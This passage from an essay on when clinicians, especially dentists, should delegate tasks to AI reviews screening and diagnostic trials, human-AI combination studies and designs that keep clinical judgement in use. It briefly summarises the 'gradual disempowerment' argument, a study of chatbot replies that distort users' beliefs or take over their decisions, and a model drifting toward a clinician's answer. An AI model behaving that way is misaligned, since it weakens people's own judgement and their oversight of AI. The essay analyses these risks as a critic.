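Dentists can check the AI more easily than these lawyers could, because they normally see the X-ray and the patient as part of the job, while a lawyer has to look up a case separately. But a lawyer's mistake is much more likely to be caught, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the citations in a brief, and the judge may too. When a dentist accepts a false mark and fills the tooth, there is usually no opponent to check the decision, and drilling removes most of the evidence.

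## When should a profession hand a task to a machine?

A professional who signs off on a machine's work without checking it adds little except someone to blame. A profession can try to make people check more carefully, or it can decide that some tasks don't need sign-off and openly hand them to the machine, with limits and a way to take them back.

The case for that idea is good, though many clinicians dislike it. Machines are now more accurate on some tasks than the people who check them, and some patients would not be examined at all without a machine. Clinicians' attention is also scarce. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is mainly about soldiers, but its suggestion that we treat human judgement as a finite resource applies to clinics too. A dentist who spends the morning approving correct output has less judgement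 left for a patient whose pain doesn't match the X-ray.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a way to examine patients' eyes at the primary care offices they already visit.

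After about four hours of training, existing staff at ten offices took four photographs of each patient's retinas. One algorithm checked whether the photographs were good enough and prompted the operator to retake them if not. Separate detectors then searched for the small bulges, bleeds and fatty deposits typical of the disease, and another algorithm combined their results to decide whether the patient had more than mild disease. No clinician read the photographs. In ordinary use, patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others should be screened again in a year.

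The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyse 819. An expert reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference answers, using wider photographs and a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. Partly because of the trial's results, the FDA authorised the system, IDx-DR, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

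The trial had weaknesses. Some of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the system. Forty participants had no completed reference reading, and if the system was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%, below the target. A nearly identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images, so performance fell when ordinary staff took the pictures and the reference standard was tougher.

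Removing the human reader also removes whatever else that person would have noticed. Six participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve that the system did not flag, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them might have had glaucoma. Another 13 had unflagged signs that can accompany a different retinal disease. Replacing a yearly ophthalmologist visit with the machine could therefore be a loss, but using the machine is almost certainly a gain for someone who never sees an ophthalmologist.

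According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the article calls exceptional. With dental imaging tools, the dentist remains liable.

### Models that outscore the doctors using them

A similar argument is emerging for diagnosis. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the plausibility of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

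The doctors had a tool that could have raised their scores considerably, but they gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting would help, since they had refined their own prompt while the physicians wrote theirs as they went. They also warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already questioned the patients, picked out what mattered and written up the cases the model was given.

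GPT-4 is now an old model, and some of the gap has closed in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, against 75% without it. The model alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract. The 87% was not significantly better than the score of either group using the model. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, its analysis appeared to drift towards that answer when it could see it.

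Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and harder cases in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name three possible diagnoses for each case. The right diagnosis was among them in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. When GPT-5 worked alone, the figure was 77.1%.

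Most of that remaining gap came from doctors rejecting good advice. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. On hard cases with a strong model, under-reliance can cause more errors than over-reliance, even though over-reliance looks like the main danger in the experiments with planted errors.

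Recent results are mixed. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a language model certified in Europe made doctors faster but no more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Sánchez's review (October 2026) concludes that AI has not been shown to improve open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but it counts only the GPT-4 trial. The nephrology trial, published in June, suggests otherwise.

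### From written cases to patients

A written case has a right answer and contains the facts needed to reach it, but patients often leave things out, and the clinician may not ask about them.

The largest test with real patients took place at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training and often see patients without a doctor, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes (GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public, 2026). Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the aided group's notes higher, but treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of that group's patients and 2.0% of the other's. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with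 the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it remains unclear whether the model reduced treatment failures.

Clinicians again ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians completely ignored 232 of the 1,000. Even if those included all 82 that the experts did not endorse, clinicians ignored at least 150 of the 918 sound alerts, about one in six. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

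A study at two Nigerian clinics helps explain why better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a model. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. The health workers were highly satisfied with the advice. A model that can only improve on what someone has written down may make the plan look more complete without helping to identify what is wrong with the patient.

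These results support delegating narrow tasks like eye screening more than delegating whole consultations. The eye system collects the evidence it needs in a standard form, but a model that reads a clinician's notes depends on the clinician's questions and examination, even when its reasoning is better than the clinician's.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, humans and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). This contradicts a common argument for keeping a human in the process, which is that the two together must beat either alone.

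The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
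| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer over the machine's. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews are also bad at knowing when the AI has misjudged one. This raises doubts about having a general practitioner oversee a specialist-level machine.

The same team's newer meta-analysis covers generative AI and updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. The October 2026 version (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and results varied too widely to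 predict from the averages how a particular clinic would do. Still, health care looks similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which teams outperformed both members less often than expected.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because when both give an opinion on every case, someone has to choose between them and may choose badly. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard has proposed dividing chest X-rays this way, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team found that AI assistance did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average, because they gave its output too little weight. He suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see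 its advice only when they are unsure.

### When a human check helps

Simple arithmetic shows when it is worth having a clinician check a tool's answer. Suppose the tool makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a tooth surface is decayed, and is right with probability a. The clinician then accepts or rejects its answer.

The final answer can be right in two ways. The tool may be right and the clinician accept it, which happens with probability a(1 − u), where u is the under-reliance rate. Or the tool may be wrong and the clinician reject it, with probability (1 − a)(1 − o), where o is the over-reliance rate. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough, because a yes-or-no question has only one other answer. Adding the two gives

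probability that the pair is right = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and the clinician checking it rejects 5% of its right answers and accepts 80% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the tool gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The clinician rejects 45 of the right answers and corrects 20 of the wrong ones, so together they get 875 right, which is 25 fewer than the tool alone.

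To improve on the tool, the clinician has to rescue more answers than they spoil:

(1 − a)(1 − o) > a × u, or equivalently 1 − o > u × a / (1 − a)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 9, so the clinician must catch more than 45% of the tool's errors. That threshold rises steeply as tools improve.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors to catch if the clinician rejects 5% of right answers | Errors to catch if the clinician rejects 1% |
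|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 20% | More than 4% |
| 90% | More than 45% | More than 9% |
| 95% | More than 95% | More than 19% |
| 98% | Impossible | More than 49% |
| 99% | Impossible | More than 99% |

The 80% over-reliance rate is close to what happened in the lung pathology trial, where pathologists ended up with the right answer in only 26 (22%) of the 120 diagnoses that the AI got wrong. Those weren't yes-or-no decisions, but the same calculation applies. To be more accurate than the AI, the pathologists could change at most 25 of its 5,144 right answers to wrong ones, or about one in 200.

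A harmful check can also look like a success. If the clinician in the example would be right 80% of the time alone, a trial comparing clinicians with and without the tool would show a gain of 7.5 percentage points. The trial would not show that the tool does even better alone unless the researchers also tested it that way. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in Vaccaro and colleagues' update included that test.

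Among other assumptions, the formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. If each error the clinician catches would have done five times as much harm as each one they introduce, the 45% requirement falls to 9%, and the clinician who catches 20% is worth having. If the errors they introduce are more harmful, the requirement rises. In dentistry, a check that mostly prevents unnecessary drilling may be worth more than its effect on accuracy suggests, while one that mostly leads dentists to drill more may be worth less.

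It also assumes that someone has measured the tool's accuracy on patients like these, and that the clinician has no better use for the time. In the eye trial, 25 of the 581 negative results were wrong. A person reviewing the negatives would have to look at about 23 sets of photographs for each missed case, and spot a problem that the system didn't. People do this kind of monitoring badly, and the same hours might be better spent treating people whose disease the system found.

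The tool's accuracy can also change. If a new X-ray sensor cuts it from 90% to 70%, a clinician whose checks used to make results worse now improves them, bringing the combined accuracy to 72.5%. A check that does slight harm when the tool works well can therefore protect a practice if the tool gets worse. Without any check, the practice may not notice that accuracy has dropped and that it now needs one. Sánchez cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The hospitals hadn't noticed the problem in routine use.

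The evidence doesn't yet support handing over the task of detecting early tooth decay. In the Amsterdam study, general dentists classified about 84% of surfaces correctly unaided and 83% with the software, while the software alone classified 81% correctly. These results are too close, and the study too small, to rank the three with confidence. But a practice that replaced its dentists' readings with this product's would gain no obvious accuracy and would miss more lesions.

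### Sensible steps, bad destination

All these calculations consider one task at a time, so a practice could get each of them right and still hand over more control to machines than it intended.

Imagine that over five years the four-dentist practice lets AI tools chart old fillings, then read routine X-rays, then decide when each patient should return, then draft treatment plans, and finally handle insurance claims. Each tool does its task better than the staff. But when the practice tested the charting tool, a dentist was still reading the X-rays and would have noticed a crown recorded on the wrong tooth. By the fifth year, nobody is looking at the X-rays, so the same error passes into the treatment plan and then the claim.

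*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes this risk in networks of AI agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input and errors compound. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all five will be right for only 77% of patients. A manager who reviewed each tool separately would see 95% accuracy for each one, but not the lower combined figure.

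Kulveit and colleagues made a much broader version of this argument in their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment". As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Who's in Charge?*, the argument begins with AI systems becoming increasingly capable across many kinds of work, including the making of culture. In health care, there is good evidence of this for reading images and for written cases, but the evidence is much weaker for live consultations. Dentists also work with their hands, which gives them longer than most before AI can do their work. Still, the best results in this area keep improving, so it would be rash for a profession to plan on AI staying at its current level.

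Kulveit and colleagues then expect people to be outcompeted and displaced from important roles. Licensing slows this down, since software can't compete for a reserved act unless a government allows it, as Utah did for Doctronic. But Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably face competition from human–AI teams before they face it from AI alone. A dentist who goes straight to the software's marks can see more patients than one who reads each image first, and a group that employs the faster dentist can charge less or earn more. Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, predicted that health systems would use any time AI saves to treat more patients, not to spend longer with each one. Under that pressure, a profession might keep all its members while they make fewer of the decisions. The pressure is absent where the machine does work that nobody was doing, which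 is partly why eye screening is an attractive case.

According to this argument, as people become less central to a system, they also lose the ability to keep it in line with human values. Sparrow and Hatherley expected authority in hospitals to move similarly, from frontline clinicians to the people who design and manage the IT. They point out that American doctors failed to stop managed care in the 1990s or bad electronic records in the 2000s, and doubt that a demoralised and closely monitored profession would do better against AI. Utah is a partial counterexample, because doctors there won a say in later programmes by objecting publicly. But their objections carried weight because they knew the drugs. If doctors stopped handling renewals, in twenty years few might be able to spot a drug like flecainide on the list.

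Even if this is right about dentists, it doesn't show that humans have lost control. When a manager uses a dashboard or an insurer uses software to overrule a dentist, power moves to other people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole, including managers and insurers, could lose control. A study of one health profession can show whether the early steps happen, but it can't settle that larger question. So far, the evidence for the early steps is mixed.

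Finally, the loss becomes hard to reverse. To go back, a practice would need dentists who can still read X-rays unaided, appointments long enough for them to do it, and perhaps an insurer willing to accept unmarked X-rays. But the Norwegian colonoscopy doctors performed about as well after losing their software as they had before getting it, so going back was possible for at least one skill after a modest period of use.

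Ranisch and Salloch argue that there is a subtler obstacle, because technology can change the standards people use to judge it, as mechanical ventilators changed how medicine understands death. Dentists who have always worked from the software's marks might see nothing missing and so have no reason to want the task back. They might be right, but an outsider could find it hard to tell whether they had made a considered judgement or just didn't know the alternative.

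### What chatbot users hand over

Sharma and colleagues also looked for small-scale versions of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that should reflect their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and health and wellness. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

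The users were members of the public, not clinicians, and the researchers mostly measured potential for harm because they couldn't see what people did next. Among conversations where users left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that could reflect a change in who left feedback.

Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, which is the finding most relevant to a profession. People may like being told what to do, at least at the time. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. But the Nigerian health workers also liked their tool, and a practice that judges its software by how much the dentists like it could easily miss a problem.

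### Conditions for sound delegation

Comparing the eye-screening system with the marks in the imagined dental practice shows what separates sound delegation from passive ceding.

| Condition | Eye screening | The dental practice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has defined the task and its limits | Adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease | The owner wanted help reading X-rays |
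| Someone has tested the tool alone, in similar conditions | Ten primary care offices with ordinary staff | The owner never tried it on the practice's own X-rays |
| The tool returns cases it can't handle | 33 of 852 patients got "insufficient image quality" instead of a result | A surface hidden by overlap can look the same as a clean one |
| A later step catches costly errors | A specialist examines everyone who tests positive | A dentist may drill a marked tooth |
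| Whoever controls the tool answers for it | The maker accepts liability by contract | The dentist answers, though others chose the settings |

Eye screening does not fully meet every condition, because a person with a false negative waits until the next screening, if they return for it. But in each row someone made a choice that others can examine and dispute.

A profession deciding whether to hand a task to a machine should compare the machine with the care patients would otherwise get. Refusing to delegate can also harm patients, such as people who go blind because they never had an eye examination. If a tool is less accurate than a specialist but more accurate than the doctor who would otherwise do the job, insisting on the specialist makes sense only if patients can see one.

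Delegation also has to stay sound over time. Someone must keep measuring the tool's errors against evidence that didn't come from the tool, such as what a specialist finds at the next examination, and must have the authority to stop using it. The people who would take the task back must be able to do it, or the practice must know who else could. A dental practice can easily meet these conditions for charting, but meeting them for reading X-rays takes much more work.

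Finally, a practice has to consider the tasks it delegates together, because one may depend on something people do in another task the practice is about to hand over. Before handing over routine X-rays, the practice should ask what its dentists notice while reading them, including the charting tool's mistakes. If nobody else would notice a crown recorded on the wrong tooth, the practice needs to assign someone to check the charts first, or have its dentists keep reading the X-rays.

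## Which ways of working keep a clinician's judgement in use?

A practice whose dentists keep reading the X-rays must also decide when to show them the software's marks. Researchers have tested four main arrangements.

| Design | What the clinician does | When the clinician sees the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Reads the image together with the AI's findings | From the start |
| AI second | Records a reading, then keeps or changes it | After giving an answer |
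| Hidden AI | Reads alone, and a colleague also reads if the AI disagrees | Never |
| Sorting by risk | Reads alone or with a colleague, depending on the AI's score | Varies |

### Who reads first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's estimates straight away. The other had to record provisional answers before seeing the estimates, and could then change those answers.

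Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they rated the AI as less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they felt they had already decided. Answering first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to advice in general.

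That is a disadvantage when the advice is good. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its output first became only slightly more accurate because they also accepted its mistakes. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the order made little difference.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians' overall scores were similar whether they saw the AI's opinion at the start or later. But those who saw it at the start scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a real decision. Similarly, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians' accuracy improved substantially in both orders.

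A practice that cares only about today's accuracy therefore has no strong reason to make dentists read first, and may have a reason not to if its software is much better than they are. The better argument for reading first is that it records what the dentist thought before seeing the software's marks. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the dentist agreed with the software or just followed it. Dentists may also remember more about the case, since AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

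Reading first needn't take much longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about the same time in both designs. Everett and colleagues' clinicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to about a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

When the tool is a language model, the clinician and the model each need to form a view independently, because the model may also drift towards an answer the clinician has already typed in. In one of the workflows in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the model analyses the case before the clinician uploads any reasoning. The clinician could still write down an opinion first without sharing it.

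### Hidden AI and second opinions

A practice can also use AI without showing anyone its answers. Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues (2024), in *AI-initiated second opinions*, tested this at the University of Copenhagen, using records of 290 patients with decay close to the pulp, the soft tissue that contains a tooth's nerve. Removing such decay can expose the pulp, which may then need more invasive treatment. The patients had already been treated in an earlier trial at six centres, where drilling exposed the pulp in just under a quarter of cases. These known outcomes are a firmer reference than expert opinion about an X-ray.

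Three experienced dentists and 25 dental students took part. The students saw each patient's X-ray and the planned treatment, and predicted whether the pulp would be exposed. An AI model also predicted this in the background. The student's answer was kept if it matched the model's. Otherwise, it was replaced with the answer of another student chosen at random.

The researchers scored the predictions with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases:

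F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted exposures that happened, and recall is the share of real exposures that someone predicted. The researchers calculated F1 for exposure and for no exposure, then averaged the two. A perfect score is 1.

| Who decides | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One student | 0.586 |
| Majority of three students | 0.608 |
| One student, with a second opinion if the hidden AI disagrees | 0.645 |
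| AI alone | 0.71 |

With the second opinions, students on average outperformed two of the experienced dentists, who scored 0.595 and 0.598. The method also required fewer extra readings than a majority vote, which needs two for every patient. The hidden AI triggered one extra reading in 1,085 of 3,624 cases (30%). Every student's average score improved, whereas voting lowered the scores of five of the better students. In an earlier experiment with the same AI, students who could see its predictions did not improve significantly.

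However, the second opinions in this study came from a computer simulation that drew on answers the students had already recorded, and nobody asked a colleague for advice. The AI also learned from patients in the same earlier trial, so it might do worse elsewhere.

A real practice would face another problem that the simulation avoided. If the system requests a second opinion only when the AI disagrees, the first dentist can infer the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question from the request. The second dentist can too, if they know how the system works and see the first answer. The practice could hide the AI's answer by also sending some randomly chosen cases where the AI agreed. Those cases could also reveal mistakes that the dentist and the AI both make, which a system triggered only by disagreement will never catch.

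Because a person always gives the final answer, the design's results depend on that person's skill. Dascalu and colleagues calculated that even a perfect AI would raise the students' average only to 0.729. The real AI scored better alone than the students did with its hidden help, so keeping human judgement in use lowered accuracy somewhat here.

Researchers have tested a version of this design with working radiologists in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This worked better than ordinary double reading. But a screening centre already has colleagues available to meet, while a dentist working alone would need to arrange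 meetings with another practice.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for any of these designs comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more.

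MASAI sorted examinations by the AI's risk score. The radiologists saw this score from the start but read the images once before turning on the AI's marks, so their first reading was partly independent. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

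| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, with seven more false alarms and 44% less reading. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The reduced reading would save about 970 hours at 50 examinations an hour, the rate the researchers assumed in an earlier report.

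ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it didn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though the researchers present these figures only as descriptive.

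The radiologists kept using their own judgement. Despite the instruction to recall, they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group, overruling the AI about 400 times. Their choices seem to have been good. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found in their interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that 136 of the 189 women recalled from this group had cancer.

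In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, hoping to influence them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Anchoring can therefore help if the scores are good enough.

### Why other designs may not be as safe

MASAI compared one complete package with double reading, so it doesn't show which parts mattered. A clinic that kept the risk scores but showed the marks immediately would be using a design the trial didn't test. One reason for caution is that, according to Lång and colleagues, earlier software that also marked suspicious areas on mammograms increased false alarms and costs, and screening programmes could not justify using it.

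The trial also gave its radiologists regular practice without AI. Before each session they rolled a die, and on a 1, 2 or 3 they read for the control group, which didn't use AI. A clinic that uses AI every day would lose this practice. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that proof of safety could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had AI-free days too, so such practice may not be enough to prevent a decline.

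In the interim report, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with low-risk scores of 1 to 7, about one in 5,000. A single radiologist read each of these examinations, knowing the score was low and with no marks to check. The overall number of interval cancers is reassuring, but it can't show whether readers became less careful with this group.

The results also depend on the people and the software. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and all readings took place at one Swedish hospital unit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better with interval cancers. Updating the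 software changes which women get a second reader, even when the update is an improvement.

Other designs have also done well in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not reduce cancer detection in ScreenTrustCAD. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI. Pooling these two studies with MASAI gives a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The review advises against using the pooled figure because the studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that routine screening of more than 460,000 women in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, though this study was not randomised.

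These results make it likely that AI can improve an organised screening programme. They don't contradict the finding that NHS readers missed more of the cancers their AI tool had missed, because a programme can find more cancers overall while its readers become worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

MASAI also had safeguards that most dental practices lack. Radiologists could send difficult cases to a consensus meeting, further tests showed which recalled women had cancer, and a cancer registry revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. Sánchez points out that even MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

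### Confidence scores, explanations and delays

Software designers have tried to keep clinicians thinking by changing what appears on the screen. Displaying uncertainty has had some success. Physicians who saw a reliability rating for each piece of advice did better than those who didn't, but the veterinary radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding and still followed some of its mistakes.

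A confidence score is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 marks with a score of 80% are correct. Many scores aren't calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues had to warn their participants that the AI's percentages might not match real frequencies. A dentist who takes an uncalibrated 90% literally may be worse off than one who sees a box with no score. Scores also don't help dentists find lesions the software has missed, because an area with no mark normally has no score.

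Explanations have a weaker record. Showing clinicians which part of an image influenced a biased AI did not stop it from lowering their accuracy. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that the usual explanations are approximations made after the prediction. They may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper for Europe's transplant society (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), warns that explanations can make clinicians more overconfident when the AI is wrong.

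An explanation should help more if the clinician can easily check it against other evidence. A box on a tooth shows the dentist where to look, and the dentist can then examine the tooth. A language model's written reasons are much harder to check.

The AI could also organise the facts without recommending anything, as some researchers who worry about clinicians' liability would prefer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this for medical emergencies. Participants' diagnoses showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy with an AI summary compared with no AI, and adding a recommendation to the summary made no significant difference either. Leaving out the recommendation may protect judgement, but this experiment gives little sign that the summary improves it.

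Designers can also slow people down, for example by showing the AI's answer only on request or by having it load while the user works on an answer. Fogliato and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that such methods reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time. Most of those studies used members of the public rather than professionals. In a dental practice, the main risk is that a hurried dentist will type anything into the first-answer box to make the marks appear. A practice can spot this by checking the quality of the first answers.

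Training is worth having because dentists can't allow for limitations they've never heard of. But physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. Sánchez suggests teaching habits, such as forming an opinion before consulting the system and practising regularly without it, instead of general facts about AI. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of teaching improves diagnosis.

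### How a small practice can measure its own control

No screen design or training course reliably prevents over-reliance, so a practice needs to check for it. Five measures together cover most of the ways a dentist could lose control of the software.

The first is to record each dentist's reading before the software shows its marks. The dentist can simply tap the suspicious surfaces on a tooth chart, as long as the software locks the answer before showing the marks. The practice can then track overrides, where a dentist rejects a mark, and what happened to the tooth afterwards. It should also track findings that a dentist drops because the software didn't mark them.

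The practice should also have dentists sometimes work with the software off and ask someone outside the practice to check the results. Recorded first readings are not a full substitute, because a dentist who knows the software's marks are coming may read less carefully than one who has no backup. Kourounis and colleagues recommend periodic "AI-off" practice for similar reasons. These sessions also let staff rehearse what they would do if the software failed or the owner cancelled it. At the end of the day, someone can run the software on the same X-rays so that no patient loses the benefit of it.

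Finally, the practice can test dentists on old X-rays for which the correct reading is now known. Some should show decay that the software missed but a dentist confirmed on later opening the tooth. Others should carry marks that wrongly indicate decay on surfaces that have stayed sound for years. The practice should keep this exercise separate from real patients' charts, where a planted error could lead to unnecessary treatment. It can also run the same X-rays through the software after each update to check whether the software's behaviour has changed.

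Dentistry has no agreed standards for how to keep clinicians' judgement in use. Sánchez proposes tracking overrides and auditing unaided work, but says both ideas still need testing and that nobody knows how often the audits should happen.

### Why an override rate misleads

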